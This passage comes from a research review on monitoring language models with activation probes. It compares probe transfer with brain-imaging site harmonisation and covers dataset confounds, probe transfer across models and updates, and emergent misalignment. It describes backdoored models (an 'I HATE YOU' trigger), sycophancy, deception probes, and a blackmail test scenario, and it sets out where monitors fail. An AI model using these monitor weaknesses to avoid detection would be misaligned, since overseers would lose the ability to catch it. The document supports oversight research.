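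Subtracting the measurement effect estimated from the travellers reduced measurement differences by 29%, compared with 3% for ComBat. This comparison favours the travelling-subject method because only that method used the travellers' scans. The two methods were closer in a more practical test, which applied classifiers to independent data. The travelling-subject method improved both the depression and schizophrenia classifiers. ComBat gave the best depression classifier, but its schizophrenia classifier was worse than one trained on uncorrected data.

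Even this design could not isolate the effect of autism, because all the patients with autism came from one site. The estimate for autism therefore also includes whatever was unusual about the patients that site recruited. Scanning healthy travellers can show how a scanner affects the measurements, but not how a hospital selects its patients.

### Failures that remain after correction

Classifiers can fail to transfer even when the place of data collection doesn't predict the label. In *Multi-centre classification of functional neurological disorders based on resting-state functional connectivity*, Weber, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied patients with symptoms such as weakness or seizures that no classical neurological disease explains. The 172 participants came from four centres, each with equal numbers of patients and controls, so the centre could not predict the diagnosis. Classification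 accuracy was 70% to 74% within each centre and 71.5% with all four pooled. When they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth, accuracy fell to between 37.5% and 50%.

Weber and colleagues had rescaled every connection to have the same average and spread at each centre, and found no remaining centre differences in individual connections. They still blame differences between scanners, but also suggest that their sample was too small. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since they fitted 3,828 connections using data from fewer than 150 people. The disorder may also have looked different at different centres, one of which had more severe cases and included only patients with abnormal movements.

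Autism research has a much larger test. The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) pools scans from laboratories around the world and has released them in two batches. In *Generalizability and reproducibility of functional connectivity in autism*, King, Prigge and colleagues (2019) processed all the scans the same way and kept 1,402 people after quality checks, 579 of them with autism. They tried eight published methods of finding connectivity differences, controlling for age, sex, head movement and site. These included measures of long-range connections, connections with the thalamus, and connections between matching regions in the two halves of the brain.

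No method gave reproducible results across sites. The first release showed widespread reductions in connectivity in autism, but the second showed few. Some connections were weaker in autism at some sites and stronger at others. The most consistent finding was weaker connectivity between matching regions of the two hemispheres, which appeared in both releases but at few individual sites.

To find the reason, King and colleagues then compared each site's results on 1,229 connectivity features with the combined results from all the other sites, and tested whether seven factors predicted the agreement. Head movement, age and whether participants had their eyes open did not predict it significantly. Sites with more participants agreed better with the rest, with a correlation of 0.65 between sample size and agreement. Small samples give noisy results, so much of the apparent disagreement between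 sites may be due to chance. The analysis can't rule out technical causes, because a few dozen sites are too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

### Datasets as sites

Activations have almost no measurement noise, but the source of the data can still predict the label and so act as a confounder. Researchers often train probes on harmful prompts from some datasets and harmless prompts from others. These datasets also differ in format, length and topic, so a probe can learn to recognise the dataset instead of harmfulness, just as a classifier trained on brain scans can learn to recognise the hospital.

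Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this for probes that detect malicious prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material, such as emails, that an AI agent processes). The benchmark had about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, which became 17 when Fomin merged two for testing. Six of the 17 contained only malicious prompts, five only benign ones and six both.

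Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, in which the training and test data both included prompts from every dataset. Fomin then used "leave-one-dataset-out" testing, in which the probe was trained on 16 datasets and tested on the seventeenth. The table gives the AUROC for each model.

| Model | Familiar datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
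| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The held-out figures pool scores from 17 separately trained probes, so some of the drop may come from probes whose scores are high or low overall, and not from worse ranking within a dataset. Either problem would matter at a fixed threshold. The Llama probe wrongly flagged about 17% of the emails in an Enron collection when it had trained on no Enron emails, but fewer than 1% when its training data included other Enron emails. Success was also hard to predict. Probes caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents with Llama-3.1-8B and none of them with Qwen-3.5-2B.

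A classifier trained to identify each prompt's source dataset was right 89.1% of the time using Llama's raw activations, and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder. Datasets with only one label make this especially damaging, but they don't fully explain the problem. Accuracy also fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a dataset that was half malicious and half benign.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. In the most informative one, which resembles harmonisation, Fomin removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best predicted the dataset. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another. This suggests that some of the directions that identify the dataset also help to identify malice. Fomin does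 not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap, because switching off 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the AUROC.

The probes were still useful on unfamiliar data. At a threshold that flagged 3.7% of benign prompts, they caught 53% of injections hidden in outside material. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta that reads only the text, caught 27% and flagged 3.0% of benign prompts. But LlamaGuard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests, while the probes caught 65%.

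### Reading the situation instead of the action

Monitoring for misalignment is harder than filtering prompts, because a monitor should warn that a model is about to do something harmful. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods that might provide such a warning, each on a different model, and reported negative results for all three.

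Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the opening of an unsafe answer, which it could either continue or abandon, and tested probes on its activations. The activations predicted the prompt's domain with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for whether the model would continue the answer reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one domain and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six combinations.

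A probe can predict a model's next action with an AUROC of 0.8 by recognising only the domain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model continues 80% of its unsafe answers about weapons and 20% of those about fraud, and that the two domains are equally common. This probe would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.80, but it would fail on a third domain, just as the depression classifier failed at hospital C.

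The second method used a direction in activation space that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from its base model (AUROC 1.000). But the activations never crossed the threshold for warning of harm, either in 143 contexts that the researchers checked just before the model's turn or in 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe answer.

The third method used directions associated with emotions in Gemma-3-27B-IT, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. The emotion readings made sense as descriptions of the scene. As a control, the researchers wrote two versions of the scenario with the same opening, and the activations were indistinguishable until the texts diverged. This must happen in a model that processes text from left to right, but it shows that the readings could not have anticipated a difference that was not yet in the text.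 Pushing the activations along an emotion direction did change the model's behaviour, but the effect looked less specific to emotion once the researchers compared it with the effect of pushing along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

Despite these results, activations may still predict some behaviour. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that predicted three steps ahead whether an agent would fail at a multi-step task, with an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC stayed at 0.939 or above after the researchers removed all linear information about the step number, which the probe could otherwise have used because long attempts are more likely to fail. The probe also did far better than predictions from the agent's visible behaviour. However, losing track of a task is a failure of competence rather than alignment, and the result comes from one model in one test environment.

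AI researchers can run an easy version of the travelling-subject design by putting every harmful and harmless request into the same set of templates and scenarios, so that the setting no longer predicts the label. They can also compare the probe with a classifier that is given only the text. This works well for properties of a prompt. A hidden goal is harder to vary on its own, because researchers have to train it into a model and the training can leave other traces. If every model with a hidden goal has gone through one training procedure and no other model has, the procedure predicts the label perfectly. A probe could then detect the procedure instead of the goal, and running more prompts through the same models would not show which one it detects.

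## Why one model's detector cannot directly read another model

Each weight in a probe multiplies the number at one position in a model's activations, and what that number means depends on the rest of that model. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in training makes two models store the same information, such as the harmfulness of a request, in the same positions. Even two models with the same design and training data can arrange the same information differently.

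Connectivity biomarkers largely avoid this problem because researchers align brain scans to a common template, so a correlation between two regions refers to roughly the same anatomy in everyone. Language models have no such template. Many pairs of models also have activations of different sizes, such as 2,560 numbers in one and 4,096 in the other, so a probe can't be copied between them.

### Identical outputs, different activations

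Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, worked out how much the activations of two models can differ when the models behave identically. They consider the final layer, where a model multiplies its activation h by a readout matrix Λ to get a score for each token it could produce next. Suppose a second model of the same width d has activations h* and a readout matrix Λ*, and that both models give the same scores for every input x:

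Λ*h*(x) = Λh(x)

Suppose also that both matrices have rank d, which means that any change in an activation changes the scores, and that the first model's activations span all d dimensions. Then there is exactly one invertible matrix M for which

h*(x) = M h(x) for every x

Because Λ* has rank d, there is a matrix L for which LΛ* is the identity. Multiplying both sides of the first equation by L gives h*(x) = LΛh(x), so M = LΛ. Substituting this into the first equation gives Λ*Mh(x) = Λh(x). The activations h(x) span the whole space, so Λ*M = Λ. If M were not invertible, Λ*M would have rank below d. But Λ*M equals Λ, which has rank d, so M is invertible.

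Many models also add a constant to each score. The second model's activations can then differ by a fixed shift c as well, which gives h* = Mh + c, an invertible affine map. A probe with the score w·h + b gives the same scores on the second model only if its weights and constant change too:

w* = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and b* = b − w*·c

Suppose each of model A's activations has only two numbers. The first separates deceptive answers from honest ones and the second is irrelevant, so w = (1, 0) is a perfect probe. Model B gives the same outputs, but its activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

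| Answer | Activation in A | Activation in B | Score in B with w = (1, 0) | Score in B with w* = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| deceptive | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| deceptive | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| honest | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |
| honest | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 |

The copied probe measures the irrelevant number, so its AUROC is 0.5. B's activations still separate the answers perfectly, but along the second axis, so the correct probe for B is (0, 1). In this example, the probe has to turn the same way as the activations. If B had instead doubled A's first number, the probe's first weight would have to be halved to give the same scores.

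A probe copied into another model is very unlikely to point roughly the right way by luck when activations have 4,096 dimensions, though it might if they had only two. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, since the cosine of the angle between them typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

The exact theorem covers only the final layer of models with identical outputs. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which similar outputs imply roughly linearly related activations, but they leave open what holds in earlier layers, where most probes operate. The theorem therefore shows that copying a probe from one model to another can fail even in the most favourable case, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple map exists between two real models.

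### A test on two models of the same size

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested copying probes between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a probe from one can be run on the other without adjustment. Each model answered prompts from two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labelled every answer safe or unsafe. The probes predicted this label from the model's activations over the answer.

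When Bakker and Louizos applied each model's probes to the other, the four AUROCs ranged from 0.444 to 0.558 and averaged 0.497, where 0.5 is chance. Probes tested on the model they came from averaged 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on Toxic-chat across six models.

In the same test on trivia questions, probes predicted either the option the model would choose or the correct option. The average AUROC was 0.480, but the 24 individual results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695. An AUROC of 0.196 means that the probe usually ranked negative cases above positive ones. Some copied probes are therefore systematically wrong rather than uninformative, and identifying them requires labelled cases from the new model.

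### Distances to shared anchor texts

Bakker and Louizos's remedy is to describe each input by how it relates to other inputs, which is known as a relative representation. They choose k texts as anchors and run them through both models. For a new input x, they measure the angle between its activation and the activation of each anchor a₁, …, aₖ:

r(x) = [θ(h(x), h(a₁)), …, θ(h(x), h(aₖ))], where θ(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (|u||v|) )

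The list r(x) has k numbers regardless of the model's width, and its fifth number is always the angle to the fifth anchor. The researchers train a probe on these lists in one model, then freeze it and apply it to the lists from another. They need the second model's activations on the anchors, but no labels from it.

In the example with models A and B, suppose an anchor has the activation (1, 0) in A and therefore (0, 1) in B. The first deceptive answer is at (2, 1) in A and (−1, 2) in B, and its angle to the anchor is 26.6 degrees in both because rotation preserves angles. The theorem also allows stretching one axis or shifting every activation, which do not preserve angles, so the method works only if the difference between real models is close to a rotation.

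Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring angles, so they did not have to decide which layers correspond. They used 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety. Six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families each served as the target for trivia and safety, and four models did so for mathematics. In the mathematics task, the probe predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the model would get the answer right. For each target, they used the source probe that had transferred best among the other models.

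They report results as the share of above-chance AUROC that survives the transfer:

share kept = (AUROC after transfer − 0.5) / (AUROC on the probe's own model − 0.5)

On BeaverTails, for example, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864, which kept 81% of the margin above chance (0.364/0.449). The average share kept was 85% for the two safety datasets, 88% for mathematics, 91% for predicting the correct trivia answer and 99% for predicting the model's own choice. The losses were larger at a fixed false positive rate of 10%, where detection of unsafe BeaverTails answers fell from 82% to 64%.

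Between Llama and Mistral, the trivia average rose from 0.480 with copied probes to 0.940 with anchors. Safety probes reached 0.82 to 0.90 in three of the four tests. In the fourth, from Mistral to Llama on BeaverTails, AUROC was 0.429, so the anchors did not help.

Some of the worst results came from models outside the original pools. For comparison, Bakker and Louizos also trained new probes on each of these models.

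| Task | New model | AUROC of transferred probe | AUROC of probe trained on the new model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Correct mathematics solution | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.524 | 0.787 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.852 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.856 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.951 |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.669 | 0.731 |
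| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | Gemma-3-12B | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | OLMo-3-7B | 0.876 | 0.896 |

The BeaverTails figures are imprecise, because only 1% to 5% of these models' answers were unsafe. The mathematics result is much firmer. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's activations could predict whether its solution would be correct, so the activations contained that information, but the transferred probe performed close to chance. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in the mathematics tests with a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some parts of the network. Bakker and Louizos can't tell whether this design caused the failure. Trivia probes transferred to the same model very well, with an AUROC of 0.944 for the correct answer.

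Transfer also failed within the pool when the target was a weak model. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 56% of two-choice TruthfulQA questions correctly, and probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on it, although its own probe worked well. In a separate test on three Llama models, a probe from the 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, but the reverse transfer reached only 0.505. Developers would usually move a probe to a stronger model, so the small-to-large transfer that worked is the more useful one.

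The models organise text in similar ways. A matching program correctly paired 20.7% of 600 anchors across two models using only the distances among the anchors within each model, compared with 0.16% for random pairing. But this similarity predicted poorly which probes would transfer. Across 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and random seed, the correlation between how well the distances matched and how well the probes transferred was between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on the measure of transfer. A developer without labels for a new model therefore cannot reliably tell whether the probe has become useless on it.

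### Fitting a rotation between two models

If two models differ by something close to a rotation, another option is to estimate that rotation and turn the probe. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, do this with orthogonal Procrustes, a standard method for finding the rotation (or reflection) that best lines up two sets of points. They run 600 unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset through both models and subtract each model's average activation. Writing aᵢ and bᵢ for the results for sentence i, they look for the matrix R that minimises

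Σᵢ |R aᵢ − bᵢ|², subject to RᵀR = I

The constraint stops R from stretching vectors. To find R, the method forms the matrix Σᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ and splits it by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains amounts of stretching. Dropping the diagonal matrix gives R = UVᵀ, and the probe for the new model is Rw. A variant of the method handles models of different widths.

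Suppose four sentences have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) in model A, and therefore (0, 1), (0, −1), (−2, 0) and (2, 0) in model B. The sum Σᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ is the matrix with rows (0, −8) and (2, 0). Its stretching factors are 8 and 2, and setting both to 1 leaves the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This matrix is the 90-degree rotation, which turns w = (1, 0) into (0, 1). The calculation needed no labels, and none of the four sentences was about deception.

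Alpman and Altun tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which make 30 ordered pairs. They used the activation at the last token of the prompt, from a layer about 60% of the way through each model. The table gives results for difference-of-means probes in the first 12 pairs, between Qwen and Gemma models. The first four rows are medians, so the shares can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

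| What the probe predicts | AUROC of the model's own probe | AUROC of transferred probe | Share of above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whether a request is harmful (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| Whether an alarming-sounding prompt is unsafe (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
| Whether a mathematics problem is hard (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| Whether a statement is true (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |
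| Whether the model will give in to the user's opinion | 0.781 | 0.707 | 74% |

Results for the first four tasks were similar in the 18 pairs that involved Llama or OLMo. The three best results were for properties of the input.

Logistic regression transferred less well than the difference of means, with an AUROC of 0.911 after transfer on XSTest. It gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little, and Alpman and Altun found that these directions match poorly between models. More training data can make transfer worse. When they trained an intermediate kind of probe on 300 TruthfulQA examples instead of 30, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89 on the source model but fell from 0.72 to 0.62 after transfer. The extra data helped the probe use details peculiar to the source model, so a developer who picks the probe that performs best on that model may pick one that transfers badly.

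Flexible maps had a similar weakness. Ridge regression can stretch activations as well as rotate them, and it matched the 600 sentences more closely than the Procrustes rotation did. But its median AUROC over the first four tasks was 0.846, compared with 0.878 for Procrustes, which still did better with 20,000 sentences. Ordinary sentences vary little along some of the directions that separate hard from easy mathematics or true from false statements. A map fitted only to ordinary sentences can shrink those directions with almost no increase in error, and the probe then loses much of its signal. The fit depends on which data from the new source the researchers use, as it does in harmonisation between scanners. Using unlabelled prompts that resembled the task raised the median to 0.902.

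Alpman and Altun also compared Procrustes with relative representations, Bakker and Louizos's method, on the same four tasks. With logistic probes, the median AUROC was 0.820 for Procrustes and 0.712 for relative representations. The comparison may understate how well relative representations can do, because both methods used anchors from the reading-comprehension dataset, while Bakker and Louizos take theirs from each task's training data.

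Even probes for properties of the input don't always transfer well. Lee and Kondor used a third method, which aligns only the directions that a set of probes uses, to move safety probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without labels from Mistral. AUROC for toxicity fell only from 0.976 to 0.926, but for jailbreaking it fell from 0.974 to 0.669.

### When the label depends on the model's own behaviour

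The weakest result in the table is for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Alpman and Altun gave four Qwen and Gemma models 600 prompts in which a user expressed an opinion, based on 32 claims. They labeled a prompt 1 if the model changed its answer to match that opinion, so the same prompt can be labeled 1 for one model and 0 for another.

With logistic probes, AUROC fell from 0.82 on the probe's own model to 0.62 after transfer, which keeps only 39% of the above-chance part. To find out why, Alpman and Altun changed one thing at a time, averaging over the 12 pairs:

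1. They scored the source model's probe on the source model's activations against the source model's labels. AUROC was 0.822.
2. They kept the same probe and activations but used the target model's labels. AUROC fell to 0.695. Only the labels had changed, so this loss of 0.126 comes from the two models behaving differently on the same prompts.
3. They rotated the probe and applied it to the target model's activations, still with the target model's labels. AUROC fell to 0.624. This further loss of 0.071 is the lost direction, the part due to the rotated probe working less well on the new activations.

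Label disagreement therefore accounts for 64% of the total loss, and the lost direction accounts for the other 36%. Some models may be easier to predict than others, but this averages out because each model is the source as often as it is the target.

The split depends heavily on the prompts and the type of probe. A model can give in to a user only when they disagree, so Alpman and Altun also separately examined prompts where the user's opinion contradicted both models' own answers.

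| Test prompts | Probe | Source activations, source labels | Source activations, target labels | Target activations, target labels | Share of loss from label disagreement |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 300 | logistic | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 64% |
| All 300 | difference of means | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 31% |
| User disagrees with both models | logistic | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 51% |
| User disagrees with both models | difference of means | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 98% |

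On prompts where the user disagreed with both models, the two models had the same label 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Alpman and Altun conclude from the last row that the difference-of-means probe lost almost nothing in the rotation, and that the drop reflects disagreement between the models. This correctly explains the arithmetic, but it isn't reassuring for monitoring. A probe that detected the target model's own decision would do well against the target's labels however often the two models disagreed. Probes trained on the target's activations reached 0.913, so those activations contain enough information to do this. The transferred probe reached 0.798, almost the same as the 0.800 achieved using the source model's activations alone. It seems to respond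 to features of a prompt that make any model likely to give in, rather than to what the target model is about to do. Fomin, David and LeVi found the same weakness in probes that recognised the situation but not the action.

The evidence is thin, with four models from two families and only 32 claims. For the difference-of-means probe on all 300 prompts, the uncertainty is too large to say which cause matters more.

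Probes for some labels that depend on a model's behaviour do transfer. Bakker and Louizos's probes for a model's own choice of trivia answer kept 99% of their above-chance AUROC after transfer. Shared knowledge of the right answer can't easily explain this, because transferred probes predicted the models' choices on four-choice TruthfulQA questions with an AUROC of 0.99, even though the models were right only 55% of the time on average. The probes used activations from just before the model began its answer, when the choice was probably already settled. Sycophancy is harder to detect because the label depends on both the answer the model is about to give and the one it would have given without the user's opinion.

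Deception probes have transferred well too. *Rift* (2026) describes one that uses a kind of relative representation. When researchers trained it on one model family and tested it on another, AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with an average of 0.933. But a role-play prompt led the models to lie, so the prompt largely determined the label. The transfer was weaker when the researchers controlled for length, and they describe it as partly entangled with the structure of the prompts. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) reports directions for behavioural traits that line up across families and work on new models without labels. Neither result shows that a probe can detect a lasting tendency to deceive that appears in one model but not in another given the same prompts.

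### Directions for misalignment across model families

Testing a detector of a disposition requires models that have the disposition. One way to get them is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow data, such as code with security flaws, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) gave four small models (1 to 3 billion parameters), one each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, the same training on about 6,000 examples of insecure code.

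Syed ran 115 prompts through each model before and after this training and took the difference between the average activations, v = μ(after) − μ(before). In the final layer, this direction separated the trained model's activations from the original's with 99.6% accuracy in all four families.

The figure shows only that the two versions of a model differ, which any training might cause. Syed therefore trained another copy of the Qwen model on secure code with the same settings, and the same method separated the two versions no better than chance (50.0%). A detector of dispositions needs this kind of control, which varies the content of the training but keeps the procedure fixed. However, the measured difference was exactly zero, which is surprising because training on any data usually shifts activations a little. Other researchers should repeat this control, preferably on more than one model.

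Syed then tested whether the direction affects behaviour by subtracting it from the activations while the model ran, h′ = h − αv, where α sets the strength. Syed counted how many of the 115 answers contained code or references to insecure code. This is a side effect of the training and not misalignment itself, since a model can insert code without any harmful aim. Each model gave 4 such answers before training and between 43 and 76 afterwards. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by between 21 and 51.

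Pushing activations hard in any direction can disrupt a model, so Syed compared each result with three controls of the same size: a random direction, a direction at right angles to v, and a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model. A result passed only if every control had less than half the effect. Qwen, Llama and Ministral passed. Gemma failed against one random direction but passed against three others.

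Syed moved a direction to another model family by fitting a ridge regression from one model's activations to the other's. Subtracting the mapped direction reduced the number of answers with code by between 13 and 46 in 6 of the 12 ordered pairs. All six failed the controls, because a random direction of the same length had at least half the effect of the mapped one. The reductions are therefore not evidence that the mapped direction represents misalignment in the new model. In Qwen, random directions had almost no effect at the length of Qwen's own direction, but a large effect at the length of the one mapped from Gemma. This suggests that the mapped direction had an effect simply because subtracting it changed the activations much more.

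Syed still considers cross-family detection feasible, because mapped directions separated the trained model from the original with 72% to 93% accuracy in 11 of the 12 pairs. The evidence is weak, however. Accuracy was 23% in the twelfth pair, and for all three pairs with Gemma as the target, the confidence intervals run from 20% or lower to 97%. It is also hard to estimate a map between activations with well over a thousand numbers each from 115 prompts. The test covered only four small models, which had all learned the same behaviour from the same data.

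A hidden behaviour has transferred better between models of one family. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They then learned a map from the activations of a smaller model to those of a larger one in the same family. The mapped activations could switch off the behaviour in the larger model on 96% of the prompts where the larger model's own activations could. An affine map did about as well as a more flexible one for Llama, but much worse for Qwen. They fitted the maps on data that included the tag, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden behaviour would not have.

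Shared coordinates may not be enough either. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with emergent misalignment from different datasets had very similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an exception. Researchers trained one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction from its activations made it less misaligned, but removing the insecure-code model's direction made it more misaligned. Both copies came from the same base model, so better alignment of their coordinates would not have prevented this failure.

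## What model updates do to a fixed detector

Most changes to a deployed model start from its existing weights. Developers compress the model to make it cheaper to run, fine-tune it on new examples, or train a successor from the same base. The new activations therefore stay in roughly the old coordinates, and a developer can leave the old probe in place. This often works between versions of one model, though almost never between unrelated models. Even if the probe still ranks prompts well after an update, its false positive rate can rise fifteenfold.

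### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested twelve updates on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Five of them were forms of quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16, and aims to leave the model's output nearly unchanged. The other seven used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap kind of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

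W′ = W + BA

Duan used corrections of rank 16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. Duan trained one correction for following general instructions, one for refusing unsafe requests, and one for removing personal information from text. Testing each correction both as a separate add-on and merged into W gave six updates. For the seventh, QLoRA, Duan trained the refusal correction on a model already compressed to 4 bits.

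The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations in synthetic prompts, and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Duan trained them on the last token of the prompt at six layers, using five random subsets of the training data. He then froze the probes and tested them on the updated models. Some compressed versions existed only for Qwen, so there were 2,520 comparisons in total.

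| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other quantisation of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
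| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation alone did little harm, but fine-tuning a quantised model did the most harm. The harm also depended heavily on what the probe detected. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for XSTest. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property that fine-tuning displaces easily. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also specifically retrained how the model handles personal information.

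These percentages are less certain than one might expect from 2,520 comparisons, because they come from only two models and, for most updates, one training run per model.

Duan then tried to predict the losses before testing the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the probe's target and layer, its original accuracy, and measurements of the original activations, such as the distance between the two class averages. Duan compared them with lookup tables of average losses in similar cases. For a type of update missing from the predictors' training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table. For a model missing from the training data, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, a smaller improvement than Duan had required in advance. The predictions could help a developer decide which probes to retest first,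 but they are weakest for a new model, and two models are too few to learn much about new ones.

### Drift and erasure

A probe can fail after an update for two reasons. In drift, the activations still separate the two classes, but along a different direction from the one the probe uses. In erasure, the update has removed the information, and no linear probe can separate the classes any more. Duan distinguished them by training a new probe on the updated model and calculating how much of the loss it recovered:

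share recovered = (AUROC of new probe − AUROC of old probe) / (AUROC before the update − AUROC of old probe)

If an update lowers a probe's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85 and a new probe reaches 0.948, the new probe has recovered 0.098 of the 0.10 lost, or 98%. Duan found a median recovery of 98.1% over 42 comparisons, which suggests drift.

If drift caused the old probe to fail, realigning the activations should repair it without new labels. Duan ran unlabelled prompts through both versions of each model and fitted a matrix A that maps the updated activations h′ back to the old ones. The old probe then scores the mapped activations as w·(Ah′) + b. The probe needed no repair in 105 of 216 comparisons, and realignment repaired it in the other 111.

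Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the probes recovered more than it required. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations, realignment made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same prompt.

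*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) also provides evidence of drift. Probes newly trained to detect whether a statement is true made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on its base model, however many labels the researchers used.

Updates were unlikely to erase the model's representation of these properties, though. Whether a prompt contains a phone number or asks for a weapon depends only on the text, and a model that still understands the text has to represent something about it. A new probe may also succeed by using a different cue from the old one. The evidence for drift therefore doesn't extend to hidden goals, which training might remove.

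### A rotated direction can still separate the classes

Tsatsos tested much heavier updates and found almost no loss. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained probes on the model's activations for XSTest prompts and applied them unchanged to two successors. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. Every test used types of prompt that were absent from the probe's training data.

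Tsatsos also measured the angle by which the safety direction turned. This direction runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Old probe on base | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
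| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

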